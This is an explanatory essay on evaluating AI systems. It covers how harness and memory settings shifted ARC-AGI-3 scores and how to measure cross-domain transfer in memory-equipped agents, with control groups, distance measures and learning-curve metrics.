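In July 2026 OpenAI disputed its models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

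OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

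When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups on games that are not public. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes during a game. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives the score and cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
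|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At the same effort level, the adapter adds 36 to 80 points. Effort changes the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

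Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning under the standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which this harness preserves. The difference may also be partly due to chance, because ARC Prize publishes the score of a single run, not an average.

The 99.9 percent is evidence of Astra's ability, because the adapter, unlike the hand-made harness for Opus 4.6, did not contain strategies for the games. It preserved Astra's own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could also remember their reasoning between moves, so in this respect the adapter comes closer to the conditions under which people played. The comparison with people also comes from testing with the adapter, where Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline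 on 96 percent of levels.

The standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down before the rest disappears. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and the shared interface allows comparisons between companies' models. ARC Prize now reports both results, as answers to different questions.

Mixing the two harnesses in one comparison is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch page put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. The Next Web observes that with the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent to Sol's 7.8. That cuts the apparent gain from 92 points to 55, which is still very large. A different harness can also greatly improve Opus 5's score. The Next Web reports that one built by NVIDIA took it from 30.2 percent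 to clearing every level.

Even the best score is limited evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize sees Astra's result as meaningful progress but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most situations people face in the real world.

By November several models had almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. This summary has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no column for the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95 percent, which matches the adapter run, so a reader of the summary alone would not know that Astra scored 62.7 percent under other conditions.

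### Setting the boundary and reporting the result

The boundary of the system under test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A company choosing a payment assistant should test the complete product, including the memory it will have when deployed. A researcher comparing models should use the same harness for all of them, after checking that the harness doesn't discard anything one of them needs.

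Anyone who claims a system is AGI should name one configuration and take every score from it. AGI Society gives an example of what can go wrong. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, came from an internal model stronger than Astra. OpenAI used Astra only afterwards, to formalise and check the proposed proof, so devising the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do.

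The evaluator should write down the system's boundary before the first run. Astra's 12 scores range from 17.5 to 99.9 percent, so someone who chose a configuration afterwards could support almost any conclusion. The description should list everything the system may carry over, who or what writes each item, and when the evaluator will clear it.

"Default settings" is too vague to identify the system under test, because defaults can change. When Astra launched, OpenAI's coding product, Codex, had an experimental feature that let the model keep notes and search earlier work after its context filled up. OpenAI planned to make this feature the default within weeks. Two evaluators who tested Astra in Codex a month apart, both with default settings, could therefore have tested different kinds of memory.

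The report should then give the score with and without each kind of carry-over. Suppose the payment assistant can consult its saved notes and search its past conversations, and four runs give these results:

| Saved notes | Past conversations | Payments booked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 90% |
| Available | Removed | 88% |
| Removed | Available | 86% |
| Removed | Removed | 35% |

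Removing either one lowers the score by only two to four points, so each looks nearly useless. But the score falls by 55 points when both are removed, because both contain the payment rule and the assistant needs only one copy. It still scores 35 percent from general knowledge and guesswork.

Testing every combination of *k* kinds of carry-over takes 2^*k* runs, or 32 runs for five kinds. Testing with all of them, with none, and with each one removed in turn takes only *k* + 2 runs, or seven for five kinds. If removing any one kind has little effect but removing all of them has a large effect, some of the kinds overlap, and a few more runs can show which.

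ARC Prize's testing policy is a good template for the rest of the record. Each model has a configuration file that specifies its name, reasoning levels and token limits. Tools are off unless the file declares them, and costs are calculated from public retail prices. Reasoning effort can limit a comparison even when the harness is the same. For instance, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16 percent at high effort, the only level there was time to test.

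Reports should list cost next to the score because carry-over can change both. At high effort, Astra's adapter run cost less than half as much as its standard run and scored 45 points higher. A different kind of memory could raise the cost, for example by adding pages of old notes to every request.

Evaluators should also keep a record of corrections. The Next Web reports that the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

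During a retention test that runs from March to June, the provider may replace the model or the harness. If the evaluator cannot keep the old version, a copy of the assistant that was never taught the material should take the test in both March and June. If the untaught copy's score also changes, at least part of the change in the taught copy's score is probably unrelated to memory.

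## Choosing domains and judging how far apart they are

After deciding exactly which system to test, the evaluator has to choose what to teach it and in which other domain to test for transfer. To claim cross-domain transfer, the evaluator needs two domains that really differ, and different names, such as "accounting" and "stock control", aren't enough to show that they do.

Researchers disagree about what counts as near or far. In the experiment *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, the near-transfer cases needed the same treatment as the cases learners had studied, but came with a new story about the patient's complaint. By that standard the warehouse problem is near, because the steps are the same as for payments. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a protocol for testing what people learn from AI fact-checking tools, uses "far" only for applying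 the same strategy in a different domain, which would make the warehouse problem far. Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) cite a review of educational psychology research which found that studies of transfer often didn't define it.

### Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions

Psychologists had argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, blamed the lack of agreement on researchers who compared "apples and oranges" because they never specified how the learning and transfer situations differed. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions, three for what the learner carries over and six for the contexts the learner moves between.

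The first three are the learned skill, the performance change and the memory demand. A learned skill can be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The procedure the assistant learned for payments in March will help in the warehouse only if the assistant can treat it as a principle about any list of dated items. The performance change could be greater speed or accuracy, or a better approach. The evaluator should pick one beforehand, since a lesson can reduce the number of examples the assistant needs without improving its final accuracy.

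Memory demand depends on how much help the learner gets. Nobody tells the assistant in June that accounting is relevant, so it has to recognise that the payment rule applies, recall it and apply it. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides transfer into the same three steps and notes that students who learned a concept often don't realise that it applies somewhere new. An evaluator can identify which step fails by giving three taught copies of the assistant different amounts of help. One reads the payment rule again, one gets a hint that an earlier lesson may be useful, and one gets no help. If they score 85, 80 and 50 percent, the assistant can usually recall and apply the rule but often fails to notice that it is relevant.

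The table applies the six context dimensions to the same pair of tasks.

| Context | Payment lesson | Warehouse test | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Accounting | Stock control | Far in vocabulary, near in method |
| Physical | Accounting software | Warehouse software with different tools | Moderate |
| Temporal | March | June, after much other work | Far |
| Functional | Real work for the company | Real work for the company | Near |
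| Social | A clerk instructs the assistant | Warehouse staff ask it for help | Near |
| Modality | A written rule | Written examples of past orders | Fairly near |

Some of these dimensions need adapting for software. For a language model, physical context is better understood as its harness and tools. Temporal distance should include both the number of days and the work done in between.

A change of time or place alone is a weak basis for claiming transfer. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018), a meta-analysis of 122 experiments, excluded studies in which only the time or place changed, although it acknowledges that no absolute line separates transfer from ordinary learning. The same rule makes sense here, because giving the assistant another payment in June tests retention, and scoring it as transfer too would count one ability twice.

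The warehouse test changes the domain, the tools and the date at once, so a failure wouldn't show which change caused it. To test the change of domain alone, the evaluator could give another taught copy the warehouse problem on the day of the lesson, in the same software. Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, so a report should give the whole row of distances, not just the word "far."

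The taxonomy doesn't say how to weigh one dimension against another, so raters who assign distances after seeing the results can always call the successes near and the failures far. *Transfer* uses the taxonomy to explain why students in one experiment applied knowledge of bat wings to aircraft, while students in another failed to transfer from one idea to another within the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. The review calls bats and aircraft the nearer pair. That may be right, since wings share a principle and two facts about evolution may not, but most people judging by topic would say the opposite.

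### Surface likeness and shared structure

Two problems are similar on the surface if they share words, objects or format, and similar in structure if the same method solves both. As the first section described, physics novices tend to sort problems by surface features. An evaluator who picks domains by name can make the same mistake.

The payment and warehouse problems look different but share a structure. Suppose the warehouse must fill its order for 900 units from batches of 500, 300 and 400, listed from oldest to newest, and the batch of 300 is on hold. As with the €900 payment, the assistant starts with the oldest item, skips the blocked one, and takes 500 and then 400.

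Conversely, two tasks can share almost every word but need different methods. Suppose another company wants each payment matched to the invoices the customer meant to pay, which it identifies by finding amounts that add up to the payment. A customer sends €700 and has three undisputed open invoices, from oldest to newest, for €500, €300 and €400. The second and third add up to exactly €700, but an assistant that carries over the "oldest first" rule would wrongly put €500 towards the first invoice and €200 towards the second.

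Test items need numbers for which the two methods give different answers. In the €900 example, matching by amount also picks the €500 and €400 invoices, so a correct answer would not show which method the assistant used.

Crossing surface with structure gives four kinds of target, and a good test includes all of them.

| Target task | Looks like the source? | Same method? | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
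| Booking payments to suppliers | Yes | Yes | Positive transfer, even from a system that goes by appearance |
| Filling warehouse orders | No | Yes | Positive transfer only if the system finds the shared method |
| Matching payments by amount | Yes | No | Negative transfer if the system goes by appearance |
| Planning a delivery route | No | No | Little or no transfer |

Planning the delivery route is a useful control task. If the accounting lesson improves route planning as much as it improves stock control, the benefit probably comes from something general, such as practice with the tools, rather than from the rule.

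The content of a lesson affects how far the learning can transfer. *Transfer* describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak in which students did not transfer more to a new problem when they were told the underlying principle, asked to summarise it, or given a diagram, but did when they saw several examples with different surface features. An assistant that has seen the rule only in payments therefore faces a harder test than one that has also seen it in a hospital waiting list. Evaluators should report how many examples the lesson contained and how varied they were, because each additional setting becomes part of the source.

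Evaluators can judge shared structure less subjectively by writing out the steps of both tasks and counting the overlap. Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, breaks human skills into very small operations that move or compare single pieces of information, regardless of subject. Learning combines these operations into larger units, and a second task benefits if it can reuse them. This account predicts transfer from payments to warehouse orders even though the tasks share no vocabulary. When evaluators apply this method to an AI system, however, the steps they write out may differ from the ones a language model uses to reach the answer.

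### Computing the distance

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, try to replace human ratings with measurements of how networks learn. To compare two domains, they train a network on mixtures of both, changing the proportions in steps from all of one to all of the other. If the domains have much in common, the network's performance on each mixture should lie close to a straight line between its scores on the two pure domains. The dissimilarity is the area between the line and the actual results:

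∫₀¹ |*V*(*p*) − [*pV*₁ + (1 − *p*)*V*₂]| d*p*,

where *p* is the share of the first domain in the mixture, *V*(*p*) is performance on the mixture, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the scores on each domain alone.

Suppose a network scores 96 percent on payments alone and 88 percent on warehouse orders alone. For mixtures with a quarter, a half and three quarters payments, the straight line between these scores gives 90, 92 and 94 percent. The network scores 86, 86 and 90 percent, so the gaps are 4, 6 and 4 points. With steps of 0.25, the area between the line and the network's scores is about 0.25 × (4 + 6 + 4) = 3.5 points, or 0.035.

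Pereyda and Holder tried the measure on small, familiar datasets. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a dissimilarity of 0.00017 from itself. Its dissimilarity from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was 0.018, about a hundred times as large. They still considered this small because much the same method works for both datasets. They also varied the gravity in CartPole, a simulation in which the system balances a pole on a moving cart. The dissimilarity between two versions tended to increase with the difference in gravity, with a correlation of 0.70.

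Their measure of complexity is based on how small a network can be and still do the task. They train many networks of random sizes, find the smallest that reaches each level of performance, multiply each size by the share of the score range it covers, and add up the results. If 1,000 weights are enough for any score up to 50 percent, 5,000 for scores up to 80 percent and 40,000 for the rest, the complexity is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = 10,000. Duplicating all the images in MNIST left its complexity unchanged, as it should, but a measure based on the amount of information in the dataset grew with every copy.

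AIQ combines complexity and dissimilarity by representing each domain as a point in a space. A domain's complexity is its distance from the origin, and its dissimilarity to another domain is the distance between their points. AIQ then moves each point towards the origin according to the system's performance on that domain, and the system's score is the volume that the points enclose. Extra tests that nearly duplicate existing ones therefore add little to the score. Among five systems tested on three variants of a three-dimensional CartPole, the one with the lowest average score was not last when ranked by AIQ.

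The dissimilarity measure has several limitations for choosing transfer pairs. It uses the absolute size of each gap, so two domains that help each other and push the results above the line count as dissimilar, just like two that interfere with each other. An evaluator should look at the direction of the gaps as well as the total. A large enough network can also learn two unrelated tasks together without loss, which can hide the difference between them. This may partly explain why digits and photographs scored as so similar. The measure can also reflect features that have little to do with subject matter. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 are both sets of small photographs, but they scored as dissimilar because CIFAR100 has ten times as many categories.

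The results also depend on which networks the evaluator uses, as Pereyda and Holder acknowledge. They haven't yet applied the method to large language models, and the computing time required would be a serious obstacle. Their experiments with small networks took roughly 950,000 hours, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of domains.

Task embeddings from machine learning take less computation than the mixture method. An embedding turns each task into a list of numbers, and similar tasks should get similar lists. In Task2Vec, which Achille and colleagues introduced in 2019, one pretrained image network processes examples from every task, and each task's list records how sensitive the network's outputs are to small changes in different groups of weights. Tasks that rely on the same weights get similar lists. Twenty tasks need 20 embeddings, while the mixture method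 requires training on 190 pairs.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an embedding that reflects mostly wording gives (4, 3, 0) for booking payments, (3, 4, 0) for matching payments by amount and (3, 0, 4) for warehouse orders. The similarity of booking to matching is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and to warehouse orders it is only 0.48. Because an embedding can show only the similarities that its network represents, the evaluator would conclude that matching is the near target, even though it needs a different method.

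A symmetric distance also can't show when transfer works in only one direction. Pereyda and Holder note that a CartPole system trained in high gravity can cope with low gravity, but not the other way round. The dissimilarity between the two settings is the same in both directions.

Another option is to call two tasks near if people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* uses this approach for a memory course in which older adults practised matching names to faces and then improved at matching names to occupations. It counts this as near transfer because scores on the occupation task correlated more closely with scores on the face task than scores on the other transfer tasks did. This approach would work badly with AI models. In Krakauer's data, one factor explained 90 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, so nearly every pair of tasks would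 look near.

Computed distances are most useful for checking human ratings. In the three-dimensional CartPole, fixing a block in place and pushing blocks towards a random point measured as similar to each other but unlike most of the other changes, which few people would have guessed from the descriptions. If the human ratings and computed distances differ for a pair, the evaluator should find out why before using the pair.

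### When the model may already know the target

A large language model has trained on much of the written record, so no domain is certain to be new to it. It may have seen the test questions, and Doleh and Chinnam cite evidence that improved benchmark scores often reflect memorised test items. It may know the method without having seen the questions. Or it may have read about the connection the test expects it to discover. For example, accounting textbooks discuss "first in, first out" as a way to value stock, so a model trained on them could already know the link between accounting and warehouses.

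Such knowledge inflates the model's plain score on the target. When evaluators compare taught and untaught copies, it is more likely to hide transfer, because both copies do well and the lesson can add little. Evaluators have several remedies, all incomplete.

Private tasks keep the questions away from developers and out of training data. Pereyda and Holder, for instance, told the outside teams nothing about the changes to CartPole until after the evaluation. But a private task may still use a familiar method. A private task about a warehouse that ships its oldest stock first is new only in its product names. Tasks may also stop being private once they are used, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep what an evaluator sends.

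Inventing a rule makes it unlikely that the model has already learned the method. The payment rule could be to settle odd-numbered invoices first, from largest to smallest, and then even-numbered ones from smallest to largest. The model knows all the parts of that rule, but no textbook is likely to contain it. However, the model has no reason to expect such an arbitrary rule to apply in a warehouse, so it would be sensible not to use it there. The target therefore has to include some evidence that the rule applies. If eight rules are plausible and each example eliminates half of those remaining, a copy of the model that wasn't taught the payment rule needs three examples to find the right one, while a copy that was taught it and tries it first may settle on it after one.

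Obscure settings, such as the storage regulations of a small port, are more realistic than invented rules. But they may still appear in the training data, which outsiders usually can't search. Experts who can confirm the right answers are also harder to find.

Evaluators can disguise a familiar setting by renaming its products, fields or tables, as one database task in Continual Learning Bench does. The model may still recognise the setting from how its parts fit together. Renaming also removes clues the model could legitimately use. If "date received" becomes "field 7," the task gets harder and looks less like the source, so the evaluator has to reassess both its difficulty and its distance from the source.

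In a pre-test, an untaught copy of the system attempts the target problems before the experiment. A high score shows that the target is a poor choice, but a low score does not prove that it is a good one. If the copy gets none of 20 problems right, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent limit. The model may also be able to use the method but fail to do so until a lesson mentions it, in which case the lesson is mostly prompting an existing ability. If the system has external memory, the copy can also learn from the pre-test, so the evaluator should discard it afterwards.

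Using private tasks with invented rules and pre-testing them on a separate copy of the system covers the most serious gaps. The evaluator still can't claim that the domain was absent from the training data, only that an untaught copy did poorly on the same problems under the same conditions.

### Building a graded set of pairs

Near and far targets also have to be equally difficult, or the comparison between them will be misleading. Suppose an untaught copy scores 90 percent on supplier payments and 50 percent on warehouse orders. The lesson can add at most 10 points to supplier payments but up to 50 to warehouse orders, so far transfer could look stronger than near transfer because there was more room to improve. Many existing benchmarks leave little room to improve. Doleh and Chinnam cite a survey that found nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning that scores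 were already too close to the top to separate models well.

Trattner's protocol is for human learners, but much of its advice on test items, including pilot tests, overlap checks and rotating lists of questions, also applies to AI systems. The following checklist adapts that advice.

1. Describe the source lesson, including the number and variety of its examples, and choose the performance change to measure.
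2. Choose at least two target domains at each of three distances: near, intermediate and far. With only one, a peculiarity of that domain could pass for an effect of distance.
3. Ask two people to rate each pair separately on the six contexts and on shared steps, before anyone sees a result. Record their disagreements.
4. Keep the tools, delay and format the same for every target unless the test is meant to vary them.
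5. Add one target that looks like the source but needs a different method, and one that shares neither appearance nor method.
6. Check the text and meaning of the target items for overlap with the lesson, and have a person look for paraphrases.
7. Pre-test every target on untaught copies that will take no further part. Replace targets on which they score close to the maximum or no better than chance.
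8. Adjust the items until untaught copies score about the same on every target, preferably between 40 and 60 percent. Use longer lists or more blocked items to make a task harder, and leave the rule alone.
9. Use enough items to tell whether the targets match. With 100 independent items and a true accuracy of 50 percent, chance can move a score by about 10 points in either direction. With 400 items, it is about five.
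10. Prepare matched lists of items and rotate them between the pre-test and the final test across copies, so that an easy list doesn't look like learning.
11. Fix the items, the distance ratings and the system's configuration before teaching the first copy.

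## Measuring transfer to a new domain

Once the targets are matched and the configuration is settled, the evaluator gives identical copies of the assistant different experience, then trains all of them to fill warehouse orders and compares their scores as they learn. Running this transfer experiment is simple, but it is harder to decide what to compare the copy with accounting experience against and which of several figures to report.

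### Running the experiment

1. Pre-test. A spare copy attempts a sample of warehouse orders. The fresh copies should later start at about the same score.
2. Source learning. One copy learns accounting. A second gets the same amount of experience in a domain that should be no help in the warehouse, such as planning delivery routes. A third stays fresh.
3. Target learning. All three copies work through the same rounds of warehouse orders. In each round a copy fills a batch of orders without help, the evaluator records the score, and only then do the staff correct the mistakes. The first score therefore reflects what the copy brought with it.
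4. Repetition. The evaluator runs everything again with new copies and a different set of accounting lessons.

All the copies need the same orders, corrections, tool calls and limits on computation in the warehouse. In *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that do scientific research, Yang, Yin and Wu point out that a system with a memory may do better simply because it gets more computation. They want evaluators to match resources and report separately any gain that comes from extra ones. The lessons for the accounting and route-planning copies also need equal numbers of tasks and corrections, and should produce about the same volume of saved notes.

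The fresh copy has had less experience in total. Whether this matters depends on what the company wants to know, and Taylor and Stone (2009) distinguish two cases in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. If the company already has an accounting assistant, the accounting lessons are already done, so only the time spent in the warehouse counts. If it is deciding how to train a warehouse assistant from scratch, the accounting time counts too, as in the composite time transfer of Bieger and colleagues. To make that decision, the company needs another copy that spends the whole training time on warehouse orders.

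### Five figures from the learning curves

Suppose the three copies get these percentages of warehouse orders right.

| Earlier experience | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| Accounting | 35 | 48 | 58 | 62 | 64 | 267 |
| Route planning | 24 | 35 | 45 | 54 | 61 | 219 |

Taylor and Stone describe five ways to measure transfer from such curves. The jumpstart is the initial advantage, and asymptotic performance is the final level. The total is the area under the learning curve, which equals the sum of the scores when rounds are the same size.

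| Measure | Calculation | Against the fresh copy | Against the route-planning copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage | Difference in round 1 | 15 points | 11 points |
| Rounds to a threshold of 50 | First round at 50 or above | 3 instead of 4 | 3 instead of 4 |
| Final advantage | Difference in the last round | 4 points | 3 points |
| Total advantage | Difference between the totals | 67 points | 48 points |
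| Transfer ratio | Total advantage ÷ the other copy's total | 67 ÷ 200 = 0.335 | 48 ÷ 219 = 0.219 |

The initial advantage is a suitable measure for testing a claim that the assistant can use its accounting lessons on its first day in the warehouse. It is the purest measure of transfer because the assistant hasn't learned anything in the warehouse yet, but for the same reason it can't show whether the lessons help the assistant learn warehouse work.

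Counting rounds to a threshold suits a claim about saving examples or training time, but the result depends on the threshold. At 50 percent, the accounting copy is one round ahead of the fresh copy. At 45 percent, it is two rounds ahead, because it reaches that level in round 2 and the fresh copy reaches it in round 4. The fresh copy never reaches 62 percent, and the evaluator should state this in the report instead of entering a number. An evaluator who can't justify one threshold in advance should report several.

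To show that accounting makes the assistant better at warehouse work in the long run, we would need the final advantage, measured once both curves have levelled off. These curves were still rising. The fresh copy improved by ten points in its last round and the accounting copy by two, so a sixth round might have put the fresh copy ahead. The data show only that the accounting copy led by four points after five rounds.

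The total advantage suits a claim about work done over a fixed period. If each of the five rounds has 100 orders, the accounting copy correctly fills 67 more of the 500 orders than the fresh copy.

The transfer ratio expresses the same advantage as a proportion, but it is still hard to compare across different tests. Taylor and Stone warn that it changes if the scoring adds a constant. Adding ten points to every round raises the totals to 250 and 317 and lowers the ratio from 0.335 to 0.268, though neither copy has learned any less. The ratio also depends on the length of the test. If the test ran for another five rounds with the copies still scoring 60 and 64, the ratio would be 0.174. Taylor and Stone consider none of the five measures fit for comparisons between domains, and recommend reporting several together.

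Compared with irrelevant experience, the accounting lessons gave the assistant a head start of about one round, with little sign of faster learning after that. The accounting copy's lead over the fresh copy is 15, 18, 18, 12 and then 4 points, so most of it was there at the start. Copies that start from the same score also improve at about the same rate. The accounting copy starts at 35 percent and reaches 62 percent three rounds later, while the route-planning copy reaches 35 percent in round 2 and 61 percent three rounds later.

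### Why a fresh system is not a sufficient control

Before it starts in the warehouse, the accounting copy has learned accounting, but it has also practiced with the company's software and learned how the staff give corrections. It may also have pages of notes in its context, which can change a model's behavior whatever they contain. The route-planning copy has the same software practice, familiarity with the staff and notes. In the example, it scores 19 points more in total than the fresh copy, so over a quarter of the accounting copy's 67-point advantage appears without any accounting experience.

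Published experiments often leave out a control group with equal experience of something irrelevant. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had built up memory and skills in one domain, let them continue learning in another, and compared them with agents that had learned only in the second. The agents trained in both domains had higher success rates in all six pairs of domains, by 3.93 percentage points on average. They also had more experience in total, and the experiment lacked this control, so the gains could come from the first domain's content or simply from more practice.

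*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) shows how much a control with irrelevant text can matter. A language model drove a simulated car along a motorway and had to make room for a vehicle joining from a ramp. It avoided a collision in 51 percent of runs with no memory, in 66 or 67 percent with either of two memory systems, and in 80 percent when the memories were replaced with irrelevant text, matched in length to the more elaborate system's prompts. Without that control, the improvement with memory would have looked like a clear benefit from experience. The extra text made the model brake earlier, which the test rewarded. A single sentence telling it to drive defensively raised the figure to 98 percent.

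The choice of score also mattered. When success also required finishing in time and keeping up speed, the simpler memory system succeeded in 67 percent of runs, the model without memory in 40 percent, and the one with irrelevant text in 29 percent. So the memory probably did contain something useful, but the collision score could not distinguish its benefit from the effect of caution. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, in a simple simulator, and the effect of irrelevant text may be much smaller with other models or simulators.

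Comparing a model with a fresh control, which has no earlier experience to draw on, can hide transfer as well as exaggerate it. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory for coding agents, gave three models a passage of everyday sentences in place of a useful record from earlier work on the same code. Their success rates fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 67.1 percent of tasks with no record, the same with the useful record, and 63.7 percent with the irrelevant passage. The useful record therefore made no difference compared with having no record, but added 3.4 points compared with the irrelevant passage. Both differences are within the range of chance, but they show how the choice of control can change the measured transfer.

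Irrelevant experience is a better control than irrelevant text when the evaluator has the resources for it, because it controls for practice with tools and feedback as well as for the effect of extra words in the prompt. However, the choice of irrelevant domain can bias the comparison. If the route planner also serves the oldest request first, its lessons will help in the warehouse and the comparison will understate transfer from accounting. If it serves the newest request first, its lessons will hurt performance in the warehouse and the comparison will overstate transfer. Using two irrelevant domains reduces the risk that an unnoticed quirk in one of them distorts the result.

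Evaluators also need to vary the source lessons. Jia and Li repeated their experiment with ten sets of eight practice drives. Each memory system beat the model without memory on only one set, the one behind the figures above, and on average memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 points. An evaluator who taught the accounting rule from one batch of invoices could also get a good result by chance, and testing that copy on thousands of warehouse orders would not reveal that the result depended on the batch.

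### Controlling what the memory contains

Even against irrelevant experience, a high score doesn't show what the assistant carried over. It may have learned a general method, or it may have found an old solution that happened to fit. Yang and colleagues define transfer as a difference in performance on unseen tasks,

performance with the memory from episodes 1 to *k* − performance with the initial memory,

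and propose comparing several kinds of memory under matched resources. The table applies their conditions to the warehouse.

| What the assistant may consult | Example | What a good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | The model could already do the task |
| Facts only | Customer names, account codes | Knowing more about the company is enough |
| Full records of past work | Every step of past bookings | Raw records are enough |
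| Successful solutions | Correctly booked payments | Copying an old answer is enough |
| Skills for one domain | How to settle invoices | Instructions written for accounting are enough |
| General skills | Take the oldest item first and skip blocked ones | The general method is useful |

If the assistant scores 70 percent with general skills and 69 percent with successful solutions, the result gives little reason to credit it with a general method. Yang and colleagues also want controls for near-duplicate tasks in the memory, prompts written for the particular benchmark, and extra computation. Evaluators should add an irrelevant-experience control, which their list omits. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting transfer as a curve over successive episodes, which shows when the benefit levels off and whether it persists as the tasks become less like the source.

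Altering the memory also tests whether its content matters. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), a paper on image-generating agents, suggests four ways to do this: remove the experience, shuffle it across unrelated tasks, replace it with outdated experience, or insert an irrelevant precedent. Shuffling is especially useful because it changes only the match between note and task, while the amount of text stays the same. If the assistant fills warehouse orders equally well with shuffled notes, it isn't using their content.

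### Frozen and sequential tests

In a frozen test, the evaluator resets the assistant's memory before every warehouse order to what it was at the end of the accounting lessons, so nothing the assistant learns from one order can help with the next. In a sequential test, such as the five-round example, the assistant starts with the same memory and adds to it as it works through the orders.

A frozen test measures whether the source lessons are useful by themselves. It estimates much the same thing as the initial advantage, but more precisely, because the evaluator can use hundreds of orders instead of one round. A sequential test measures whether old and new lessons work well together, which is closer to how a company would use the assistant.

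Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, ran both the frozen and sequential tests. Agents first learned household tasks in a text-based simulation and then attempted science experiments in another. In the frozen test, an agent using the memory system mem0 made 51.7 percent progress on average, against 48.8 percent for the same model with no memory. In the sequential test, the mem0 agent made 50.7 percent progress when it started with an empty memory and 22.6 percent when it started with the household memory. The household experience appeared to help slightly in the frozen test but lowered progress by 28.1 points in the sequential test.

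The experiment doesn't establish why. Household notes and science notes may have competed in the memory's search, or the system may have combined them badly. The figures also come from single runs without matched computation, and mem0's sequential comparison covered fewer tasks than most of the others. Still, a frozen test would have missed this kind of problem, because the two sets of notes never build up together in such a test.

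Evaluators should compare the frozen accounting copy with a fresh copy that also attempts every order separately, and the sequential accounting copy with a fresh copy that learns from the same sequence. An evaluator who compares the sequential accounting copy with a fresh copy that starts over each time will mistake ordinary learning in the warehouse for transfer. Route-planning copies should take both tests as well.

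The agent's memory must also contain only what the evaluator means to test. *PlugMem* (2026) reports a largely frozen test on web tasks, but the researchers added a few human demonstrations to the agent's memory before the test began. This is a reasonable way to build a useful assistant, but measuring what an agent carries over from its own experience requires another run without the demonstrations.

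### Negative transfer

Transfer is negative when the source lessons make the assistant perform worse than the comparison copy, so it also depends on the choice of comparison. In the driving experiment, memory did better than no memory but worse than irrelevant text on the collision score. The first difference suggests that switching the memory on is useful, while the second casts doubt on whether the remembered content helped. A report should give both differences and say which one it calls transfer.

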